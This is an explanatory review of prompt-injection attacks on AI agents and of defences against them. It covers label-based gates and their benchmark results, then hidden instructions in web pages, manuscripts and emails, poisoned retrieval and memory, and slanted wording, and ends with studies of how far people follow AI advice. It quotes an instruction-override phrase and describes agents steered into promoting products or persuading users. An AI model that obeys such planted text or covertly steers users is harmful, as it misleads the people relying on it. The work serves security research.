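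A gate that blocks every call satisfies relative security, because the reference agent is equally useless, so someone has to check separately that the agent can do its job. The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose a task lets strangers guess a secret code and tells them whether they were right. An injection that makes the agent send the whole code then counts as secure, because for any two possible codes, some guess would have told them apart.

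Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so the theorem doesn't address a payment to the wrong account or a misleading recommendation. Dongol also formalizes agents with a quarantined model. Injections that reach the quarantined model can't make calls, but they can corrupt its answers, and in the formal model the attacker chooses those answers freely.

### What an attacker can still change

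Even if a planner works from the user's request alone and chooses the right tools, an attacker may still be able to change the values it passes to them. The strict rule for actions would block such a call because it requires every argument to be trusted. But when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they used a looser rule for payments, bookings and password changes. It checked whether the choice of tool was trusted, but not whether the arguments were. If a user asks an agent under this looser rule to pay the bill in a file, and the planner passes on the account number without reading it, the payment goes through even if a forger wrote that number. The strict rule would block that payment, but it would also stop the agent from paying any bill whose details came from outside.

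In other tasks, an attacker can change which steps the agent takes. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed series of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the stored data is. Otherwise, the task is data dependent.

Forwarding a summary of three emails is data independent, because the planner can write the same calls with the same variable names whatever the emails contain. Adding a meeting to the calendar if one of the emails contains a request for it is data dependent, because the right calls depend on whether the request is there. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing agents, about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks are data dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks.

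For a data-dependent task, some information from the untrusted text has to reach the planner. FIDES can limit it to a yes or no from the quarantined model, which is too short to contain an instruction. In one example, the user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and reserve a room for four nights in January if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and ratings, the planner receives only the word "true", and the agent makes the reservation. An attacker who can influence the reviews cannot change the hotel or the dates, because they came from the user. But if the attacker can get the quarantined model to answer "true", the agent will reserve the room even if the hotel's rating is 4 or lower.

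In the same example, the agent's answer poses a difficulty because it is supposed to include a summary of the reviews, which is untrusted. FIDES therefore puts a variable name in its place. The paper notes that the agent could show the summary if untrusted text in the answer is acceptable. The user can then choose between a placeholder and text that the hotel's reviewers, honest or not, could influence.

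An attacker can also exploit data that an agent saves for later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a hidden instruction. A gate has nothing to stop on Monday, because the agent only reads and saves a document. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The request is genuine and paying is the right action, but the money would go to the attacker. A gate can catch the problem only if the saved account number still has its untrusted label.

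### Fixing the whole plan before reading anything

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, addresses most of these problems by planning earlier and checking more. The planner runs once per request, before any tool, and writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A step can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, display something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat an action for each item in a list. A separate program then tracks integrity and confidentiality labels through the plan and rejects it if, for example, untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input.

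If SPA rejects a plan, the request fails and the planner doesn't get a second attempt. This is deliberate, because an agent that revised its plan in response to errors or tool results would let an attacker's text influence the revisions.

SPA also labels decisions, which explicit secrecy does not cover. Every step inside a branch gets the label of the branch's condition. If an agent reserves a hotel only when some untrusted reviews are good enough, SPA treats the reservation as untrusted, even if the hotel's name and the dates came from the user. If the reservation tool requires trusted input, SPA would then reject the plan.

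Labels also last between requests. On Tuesday, the planner learns from a short description that a stored invoice exists, but it doesn't receive the contents. The plan it writes retrieves the account number and passes it to the payment tool. The number still carries the untrusted label it got on Monday, so if the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before any money moves. SPA would reject the plan even if the invoice were honest, because Acme's real account number would also have come from outside.

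Untrusted text keeps its label when the quarantined model processes it. A summary of an untrusted email is also labeled untrusted, so an attacker can't use the model to "launder" text, as Girrens and Wang put it, into something a sensitive tool will accept.

Unlike FIDES in its default form, SPA checks what the user sees. The deployer sets a policy for the screen, as they would for a tool. If an item in the answer fails the policy, SPA replaces that item with a redaction marker and shows the rest. It doesn't reject the whole plan, because displaying text has no outside effect of its own and the user may still benefit from the other items.

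This puts a gate where the purchasing manager needs one, but it is hard to see how the manager should set it. If the screen accepts only trusted text, the comparison of pump suppliers shows only redaction markers, because every supplier's page is untrusted. If it accepts untrusted text, the attacker's firm still appears at the top of the list. The label records that outsiders could have shaped the recommendation, but that is true of every recommendation based on suppliers' pages, so the label doesn't help the manager tell a good one from a bad one.

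### What the benchmark counts as an attack

The test results for these systems depend heavily on what AgentDojo measures. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving the cheapest of the top-rated hotels in London, with attackers' goals, such as emailing out a security code or sending as much money as possible to a given account. For each goal, a short program checks whether the attacker achieved it, usually by inspecting the state of the simulated world after the agent finishes. The researchers used code instead of a language model for this check because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging the result.

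That choice makes the scores reliable, but it favours goals that code can recognise. A short program can check whether an email went to the attacker, but not whether a summary is slanted. AgentDojo does record how often an agent completes the user's own task while under attack. Those checks can cover the answer, so they would catch an injection that made the agent miscount the day's appointments. In the original tests, most models' completion rates were 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

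Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injections. With variables and a quarantined model but no label checks, FIDES carried out 21, because the planner could still choose to inspect hidden text and then obey it. With label checks, it carried out none. This result is more impressive because the gate worked even with GPT-4o, which is much easier to fool than current models.

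The researchers reached those totals after manually removing some cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks. Some were benchmark errors, such as counting a call that the gate had blocked, but others were text-only attacks. For example, one injection in AgentDojo's travel tasks is meant to make the agent say that the user should visit a particular place because it is incredibly gorgeous. The paper states that FIDES does not protect against such attacks, because they neither change the planner's steps nor leak secrets. The text would still be correctly labeled as untrusted, and an interface could show that label to the user or use it to block the text.

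That is a consistent position for a system meant to protect actions. But it means the zero shouldn't reassure someone who wants travel advice, because FIDES was not designed to stop the attack most relevant to them.

### The cost in completed tasks

The checks also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed when no attack was under way. The agents used OpenAI's o1, the stronger of the two models that Costa and colleagues tested.

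| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with label checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding text in variables lets the agent complete many of the tasks that the checks would otherwise prevent, especially the Slack messaging tasks. In the travel tasks, an ordinary agent loses little even without this, because many of the tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to block.

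Hiding text can also lead to worse decisions. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject line, which was hidden in a variable. The agent broke no rules, and the benchmark counted the task as complete, but the agent had acted on less information than it could have had.

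Labels similarly reduced the share of tasks that SPA completed. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own version, AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into several requests so that later ones depend on stored results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and ran 949 attacks on each configuration. With labels on, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo-MQ. Even the second figure overstates the danger, because AgentDojo's scoring counted two runs as successes although SPA had rejected the plan. When nobody was attacking, SPA completed 53.0% of the AgentDojo tasks with labels off but only 29.0% with them on. On AgentDojo-MQ, it completed 62.5% without labels and 35.3% with them.

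Most of SPA's protection came from fixing the plan in advance. With labels off, only four of the 949 attacks on the original tasks succeeded. All four were in one banking task, in which a quarantined model processed injected text and its output went on to sensitive tools, causing three unauthorised transfers and a password change. Labels stopped those four attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. A bank might accept that loss, but many users of a general assistant would not. Girrens and Wang also caution that the attack they used was not designed for stored data, so the low figure for AgentDojo-MQ is weak evidence of how SPA would fare against an attacker who deliberately plants something for a later request.

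They consider some loss inevitable, because legitimate work often requires an agent to act on outside information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about agents that need to follow external documentation. One remedy would be to relax the requirements for particular arguments, but an attacker could then change those arguments. Another is to relax the restrictions on the model that reads untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that lets such a model call tools and uses label checks to limit which calls it can make after reading. This gives the agent more freedom, but the checks don't cover what the model tells the user.

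### Planning around the rules

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons are unfair to label checks. In practice, agents without label checks don't carry out every payment or deletion on their own, because products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential steps. A system that can prove a step is safe doesn't need to ask. The researchers therefore count how many approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, and what share of tasks it can complete without any.

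PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the rules. Tool descriptions mark which calls are consequential, and the planner must justify inspecting a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted text, so one question replaces a series of approvals. On AgentDojo with GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without any approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 35.1% for an agent that asks before every consequential step. Across all the tasks each system completed, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 7.3 approvals, FIDES 41.3 and the agent that always asks 52.0.

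These results weaken the argument that strong gates make agents useless. On a second benchmark, in which agents post comments and vote on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without any approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent, partly because injected instructions no longer distracted the planner.

But the rules do not restrict the agent's answer, and a planner that tries to avoid interruptions will naturally use that freedom. In one run recorded in the paper, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link, which should be in a recent email. PRUDENTIA reasons that it will not need any consequential tools after reading the untrusted text, so it does not need to ask the user to vouch for anything. It opens the calendar descriptions and the body of an email, and copies the link into its answer.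 A note in the record marks one calendar description as a place where an attacker would put an injection.

In that run, the mailbox held two possible emails, one from the company's domain and one from an AOL address, and the agent used the one from the company's domain. Costa and colleagues had found that FIDES returned the wrong link in the password task because its planner could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. A user who follows a wrong link and types in a password gives it to whoever wrote the email, and the gate cannot prevent this because there is no tool call to block.

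## How text changes an agent's plans, summaries and recommendations without a forbidden action

In the password example, the agent copied a link from an email into its answer. An attacker's text can also change an answer less directly, by affecting what the agent notices, how it weighs the evidence or what it remembers from an earlier session. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts such attacks by the part of the agent they target.

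The group uses "trap" for any content that someone has designed to mislead or exploit an agent that reads it. Traps aimed at perception exploit the gap between what a page shows a person and what software extracts from it. Traps aimed at reasoning contain no open command and use wording or framing to lead the agent to the attacker's conclusion. Traps aimed at memory leave false or slanted material where the agent will retrieve it later. Traps aimed at action try to make the agent misuse its tools, for example by sending out private data. (Two further categories concern groups of agents and the people who oversee them.)

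Action gates address only the traps that target an agent's actions. According to The Decoder, Franklin said that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work, and measured success rates vary widely.

### Hidden instructions that alter a summary

A web page can contain text that a browser never shows its user, such as a programmer's comment in the page's code. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a comment containing an instruction for an AI reader to summarise the page as a five-star review of "Product X".

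Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, measured how often such text changes a summary. They built 282 simple web pages, half of them clean and half with a hidden instruction. They gave two openly available models each page's full code as well as its visible text, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. Verma and Yadav then read the summaries and judged that the hidden instruction had influenced 41 of 140 (29%) for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 (16%) for Google's Gemma 9B. Only four of the eight hiding methods influenced any summaries.

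Verma and Yadav quote only one altered summary. The page contained customer reviews and a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, and the summary began "Avast ye, matey!" Readers would probably notice that this wasn't a normal summary. Verma and Yadav report that some other summaries misstated facts, but they give no separate count. So 16% and 29% are the rates at which hidden text had any noticeable effect, and the rate of misleading summaries may be much lower.

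Some authors have tried the same method in their own scientific papers. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and many of them now use AI to help. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts with such instructions on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before publication. In ten of the 18, the hidden text simply demanded a positive review.

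Lin found none on four other preprint servers or in published papers. The 18 are a lower bound, because authors could add the text when they submit a paper for review and remove it before posting publicly. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral trap would not need an instruction to praise the paper.

An action gate would not have fired on any of these papers, because the model's only output is the review.

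Lin's cases do not show whether the instructions worked. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, using twelve models to review 898 papers from two leading AI conferences. They began each paper with a short instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give only a positive review, in a special font that made it look like a copyright notice to human readers. Of the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave about three-quarters a higher score with it, and most of those reached 8 or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5% of the papers it had scored below 8, and only 1.8% reached 8 or more.

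The reviewer's request can also cancel the effect of a hidden instruction. When Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments on a paper, the instruction did not change the output.

Job applicants have used hidden text too. Lin mentions résumés with white-text instructions for automated screening systems, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes one with an instruction to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Neither says how common this is. If the screening tool only produces a score, a gate has nothing to check. If the tool also sends interview invitations, a gate could hold each one for a recruiter to approve, but the recruiter would still see the inflated score.

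Mascellino mainly describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026. Each email had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. Hidden text in the same email could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. A recipient who had overlooked the email might then go back and open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

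In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction to falsely list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task in the summary. Reading the inbox and writing the summary would not trigger a gate. The employee might then change the details in the company's accounting software, which the assistant's gate does not control. If the employee asked the assistant to make the change instead, a gate that requires approval would leave the decision to the person the summary had just misled. A gate with strict integrity labels could still block the change, because the new account number came from an outsider's email.

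### False facts in retrieved documents

Many assistants answer questions by searching a store of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, and adding the best matches to the model's context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a document to the store can put a false statement in it and wait for someone to ask about that subject. The attack works if the search retrieves the document and the model accepts the false statement, even if the document contains no instructions to the model.

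Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Zou and colleagues added a handful of carefully prepared documents to a large store that a model searches, and reliably changed the model's answers to questions they had chosen in advance. The size of the store gives little protection because the model reads only the few documents that the search returns, and most of those can be false even when thousands of others in the store are accurate. Franklin and colleagues point out that attackers could plant such documents by publishing them on websites that the store's owner copies from, or by uploading them to a shared company folder.

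The question and answer involve one permitted search and some text, so a gate would not block them. False material can also affect an agent's plan for a larger job. Barracuda describes poisoned online documentation that could make a coding assistant add a line to a program's login code that sends users' passwords to an attacker. The assistant's job is to edit the program, so it has permission to do so, and a gate that allows edits to project files would allow this one. The passwords would leak later, when the finished program runs without the assistant.

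### Loaded and authoritative wording

A text's tone can also influence an agent. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a product page that uses the phrase "the industry-standard solution", which sounds like a fact and is hard to check. They expect a model that summarises many such phrases to reproduce some of their slant.

Several experiments kept the substance of a task fixed while changing what the model read. In 2025 Germani and Spitale changed only the name of a text's supposed author, and models evaluated the same text differently. Shafiei and colleagues gave models equivalent mathematics problems phrased with "more", "less" or "equal", and the answers shifted in the direction the wording suggested. Ben-Zion and colleagues had shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries on a fixed budget. The agents chose less nutritious baskets, and the effect was large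 across models and budgets. A spending limit would not have caught this, because the agents stayed within their budgets.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested wording in much more detail. They took 80 papers that conferences had rejected and changed only the abstract, the short summary at the start, which made up about 3.5% of the text. The experiments, data and conclusions stayed the same. They tried three kinds of change:

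- a paraphrase that kept the original meaning
- a new abstract that faithfully described the paper
- an abstract that exaggerated the paper's contribution

For each kind, a program generated a series of versions and kept the one an AI reviewer scored highest. The researchers then collected eight AI reviews of the original paper and eight of the altered one. They counted the attempt as a success only if the average score rose and a statistical test gave less than a 5% probability of such a difference arising by chance.

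The method succeeded for about 38% of papers when the best of the three versions of each paper was counted. When it worked, the average score rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. With three attempts per paper, chance alone would produce a success for at most about 14% of papers (1 − 0.95³). The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and under 30% for borderline papers. In one case, a paraphrase with the same meaning raised a paper's score from 3 (reject) to 6 (borderline accept).

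The scores for soundness and contribution rose although the science had not changed. They rose more than the scores for presentation, which a clearer abstract might justify raising. By the researchers' measure, the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones, and the faithful rewrites were slightly less fluent. This is close to a direct test of judgment integrity, the requirement that irrelevant additions leave a decision unchanged, and the AI reviewers failed it. The researchers assume that human experts would rate both versions about equally. This assumption is safe for a paraphrase but less safe for an exaggerated abstract, which a careful human reviewer might mark down.

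The method worked less well on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. The researchers used only the faithful rewrites, which had been the most successful kind. Scores rose significantly for four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the abstract mattered less because these papers are about twice as long.

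A journal could not catch such rewording with a gate. Forbidding it would also be hard, because every author is expected to work on the abstract. Hidden white text is easier to forbid because it is clearly deceptive once someone finds it.

### Selection and order of sources

An agent that compares products or summarises the news reads only some of the available pages, so an attacker can influence the answer by changing which pages it reads. Franklin and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Clop and Teglia that tampered with the search component. For certain questions, the component then favoured documents with instructions to promote the attackers' services or insert harmful links. The model's behaviour did not need to change, because it was working from the documents it received.

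A website can also show agents a different page from the one people see. Franklin and colleagues cite Zychlinski, who described in 2025 how a site could recognise an AI visitor from technical details of its browser and serve it a version that looks identical but contains different text. This makes the assistant's answer harder to check. If the purchasing manager clicks on the source for a claim about a pump, the manager sees the version served to people and may conclude that the assistant made a mistake.

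The order of the material can affect a model's answers independently of its content. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that models answered questions better when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. An attacker could therefore benefit if a rival's strongest evidence happened to be in the middle of the context. Brucks and Toubia found in 2025 that the order and labels of options also bias models' judgements.

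Li, Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. Moving their hidden instruction from the start of a paper to the end increased the share of low-scoring papers whose scores improved from about three-quarters to 91%. Repeating the instruction up to nine times brought no consistent benefit. They tested the position of a command, so their result is less informative about the position of honest evidence. Someone who controls one web page among ten also usually can't choose where the agent will place it, though a higher search ranking might help if the agent reads results in order.

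In all these cases the agent makes the searches its user would expect. A gate could restrict the agent to approved websites, but it has no basis for blocking approved pages because of the order in which they arrive.

### Changed criteria for a judgement

Three of the manuscripts that Lin found had much longer hidden instructions than the rest. Besides demanding praise, these instructions listed the strengths that a review should discuss, such as novelty and technical rigour, and limited the weaknesses to trivial ones, such as figure formatting and small details of the method. A model that followed them would produce a review with both praise and criticism, which an editor might find more believable than praise alone.

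In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a provider attached general instructions to its own product's page, which changed the criteria behind the agent's recommendations. In the environment with the largest effect, GPT-5 recommended the provider's product in 42.9% of cases with neutral content and 99.8% with the instructions. In the other two environments, the share rose from 47.5% to 95.6% and from 36.0% to 73.5%.

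Wang and colleagues also tested the instructions separately. In the first environment, an instruction to keep the product in focus raised recommendations from 43.1% to 81.3% on its own. Adding an instruction to connect the product with the user's needs raised them to 93.1%. With both instructions, the agent was in effect judging the product by whichever of the user's needs it met.

The method has limits. The researchers promoted only products that were compatible with the user's main requirements. The simulated users rejected every proposal that named the wrong configuration, including the longest and most detailed. The instructions were also less effective for products that were worse and more expensive than competing products.

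In a second experiment, the provider wanted the user to agree to something, such as attending an event or taking on unpaid work, during a conversation of up to five exchanges. GPT-5 materially supported the provider's goal at some point in 92% of conversations, up from 32% without the instructions. It usually backed off when the user resisted, with its next reply supporting the goal in only 31.3% of cases, compared with 20.8% without the instructions.

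Worked examples can also change an agent's criteria. Developers often show a model a few solved cases so that it learns how to classify the next one. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhao and colleagues tampered with the examples or the prompts around them. The attack produced the intended result 95% of the time on average, across models of different sizes. An agent that takes its examples from a shared file is open to the same attack.

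None of this would trigger a gate, since a recommendation, a review and a classification are all answers.

### Notes planted in an agent's memory

Many assistants now keep notes across conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style or project details. An attacker who can add a note may influence answers for weeks, including answers to questions unrelated to the page the note came from.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying this for marketing. Over 60 days, its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional notes. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and financial services. One was a security vendor. Many of the links sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with a request already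 filled in. The request is to summarise the page and also to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source on cryptocurrency. Free tools make these buttons easy to add to a website.

The figure of 50 is the number of attempts. Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

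A gate might fire when the assistant saves the note, but only if the designer treats saving a note as a consequential action. Even then, integrity labels may not help, because the request arrives in the box where the user normally types, after the user's own click, so the software will probably label it as trusted user input. SPA's lasting labels, which caught the forged invoice, would preserve that mistake. When the user asks for a recommendation weeks later, the assistant consults its notes and answers without triggering a gate. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on the advice of an assistant with a planted note.

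Franklin and colleagues cite two controlled experiments that attacked agents' stored records. In 2024 Chen and colleagues altered a small fraction of the records so that particular words in a later request would retrieve the altered ones. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the agents behaved almost normally on other requests, which makes it difficult to notice in routine testing. Chen and colleagues had to alter the records directly, but Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can plant records through ordinary conversation with the agent.

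### What newer models resist

The peer-review experiment by Li, Xiong and colleagues included older and newer models from the same companies, so it gives some idea of whether hidden commands are losing their effect. For each conference, the table shows the percentage of low-scoring papers whose score rose when the researchers added the command.

| Model | Released | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
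|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96.4 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | March 2026 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly, and Anthropic's small model also resisted well. The researchers counted even small rises in score, so part of the remaining 10% or so may be ordinary variation between reviews. Google's fast models did not improve at all in almost a year. Newer models are therefore not always safer, and a user who doesn't know which model a reviewing tool runs on can't assume it ignores hidden commands.

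Rewording seems to have remained more effective than hidden commands. Both sets of peer-review experiments tested GPT-5.4 Mini. The hidden command raised the model's score for 8% to 22% of low-scoring papers, depending on the conference, and never to 8 or above. Li, Zhang and colleagues obtained statistically significant score increases for about 38% of rejected papers by changing only the abstract. Abstracts they tuned on one model often worked on another too, though less frequently.

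The two results aren't strictly comparable. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched through many versions of each abstract for one that got a favorable response from the model, whereas the hidden command was a single well-known sentence that developers have had years to train against. An attacker who put the same effort into the command might do better than 22%. Still, the rewording results show that a model can resist a familiar command and yet be swayed by slanted text. They also show that an attacker doesn't need to lie, since the faithful rewrites worked better than the exaggerated ones.

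The clearest recent comparison for plain falsehoods is still Saxton's fake council page, where the agents rejected every instruction they received but accepted the invented charge. That test used only one page and a few runs. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments on false documents and planted memories, but these date from 2024 and 2025, and models have changed considerably since.

Commands also still work sometimes. The provider's text in Wang and colleagues' experiment consisted largely of instructions, and GPT-5 followed them almost every time in one environment. This is probably because they asked for things a helpful assistant does anyway, such as relating a product to the user's needs. Advice on how to present a product is also normal on a product page, so it is less conspicuous than an order to ignore all previous instructions in a scientific paper.

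Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, although the agents completed the attacker's whole goal much less often. An unfinished attempt does no harm when the goal is a payment, but partial influence can be enough to change a recommendation, because the attacker may only need to move a product from second place to first.

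## How far people follow what an AI tells them

An attacker who moves a product from second place to first in an AI's ranking gains nothing if the buyer ignores the ranking. Researchers have measured how far doctors, shoppers, people screening job applicants and people discussing politics follow AI advice. An AI's answer can change which option a reader chooses, leave out something the reader needed, or persuade the reader of a claim. Experiments on one of these effects are a poor guide to the size of the others.

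### Choices that follow a recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for job interviews. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then picked three candidates. Names and club memberships suggested that two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Another group of people had already rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers threw out any round in which a participant picked him. In every remaining round, the participant therefore had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

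Participants did one round alone and the rest with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI but that the researchers had set in advance. For well-paid jobs, participants working alone favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. In rounds with a milder bias, based on what the researchers had measured in real models, participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the AI did.

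Following the AI didn't leave these participants with a worse choice, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The experiment therefore shows how people choose between equally good options under time pressure, but not that they would follow an AI to an obviously worse candidate. Many real decisions are also between options of similar quality, including the choice between several similar pumps.

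Disliking the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice. People who say they ignored an AI's suggestion may still have been influenced by it.

Shoppers also follow recommendations when they get to keep what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others talked to an assistant running on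 one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no steering scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
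|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Assistant, sponsored books listed first | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Listing the sponsored books first made no significant difference compared with the search page. The large increase came from what the assistant wrote about them, and the increase was similar for all five models. Fewer than a quarter of the people whose assistant openly promoted books reported any bias. Those who did notice could usually identify the promoted books.

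The experiment also gives some idea of how much harm this did. Each participant could swap the book for a dollar, and people whose assistant had promoted books were about as likely to keep theirs as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share of these people keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. They had little to regret, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were on average as good as the others. An attacker has more reason to promote a product that people would not choose on its merits. Buyers might resist that more strongly, as the simulated users in Wang and colleagues' experiment did when the promoted product was worse and more expensive.

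### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid "automation bias." It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't point it out.

A randomised trial with doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured errors of commission in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose whether to look at suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the doctors suggestions without errors, and gave the other half suggestions with deliberate errors on three of the six cases.

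Assessors who didn't know which doctor was in which group scored the reasoning. Doctors with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with some wrong suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The gap in how often the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct was larger, at 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes cases from doctors who never saw the bad advice.

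The scores cover all six cases, but only three included wrong suggestions. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the other three, the wrong suggestions lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. That is a large effect for optional advice on a subject the doctors knew well. The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone. All the doctors had also taken the course, which may have prevented some mistakes.

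Errors of omission are harder to catch than false statements. A doctor reading an AI's list of diagnoses can disagree with a wrong one, but nothing on the list prompts them to consider one that is missing. Similarly, if an inbox summary leaves out a colleague's warning about a deadline, it still looks complete, and the reader has no particular reason to open the original emails.

Models sometimes omit information even when no attacker is involved. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews with the originals. In 10.12% of cases, the summary gave disproportionate weight to the beginning of the text. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, such a summary may omit the complaint. In 26.42% of cases, the summary's overall sentiment differed from the source's,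 for example neutral where the original was negative.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, for items such as headsets and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Each reader saw only one version, so those given a summary could not tell what it had left out.

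The difference is 32 percentage points, so people who read the summaries were about 60% more likely to buy, not "32% more likely" as the university says. The researchers also picked examples in which the sentiment had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, so this is not the effect of a typical summary.

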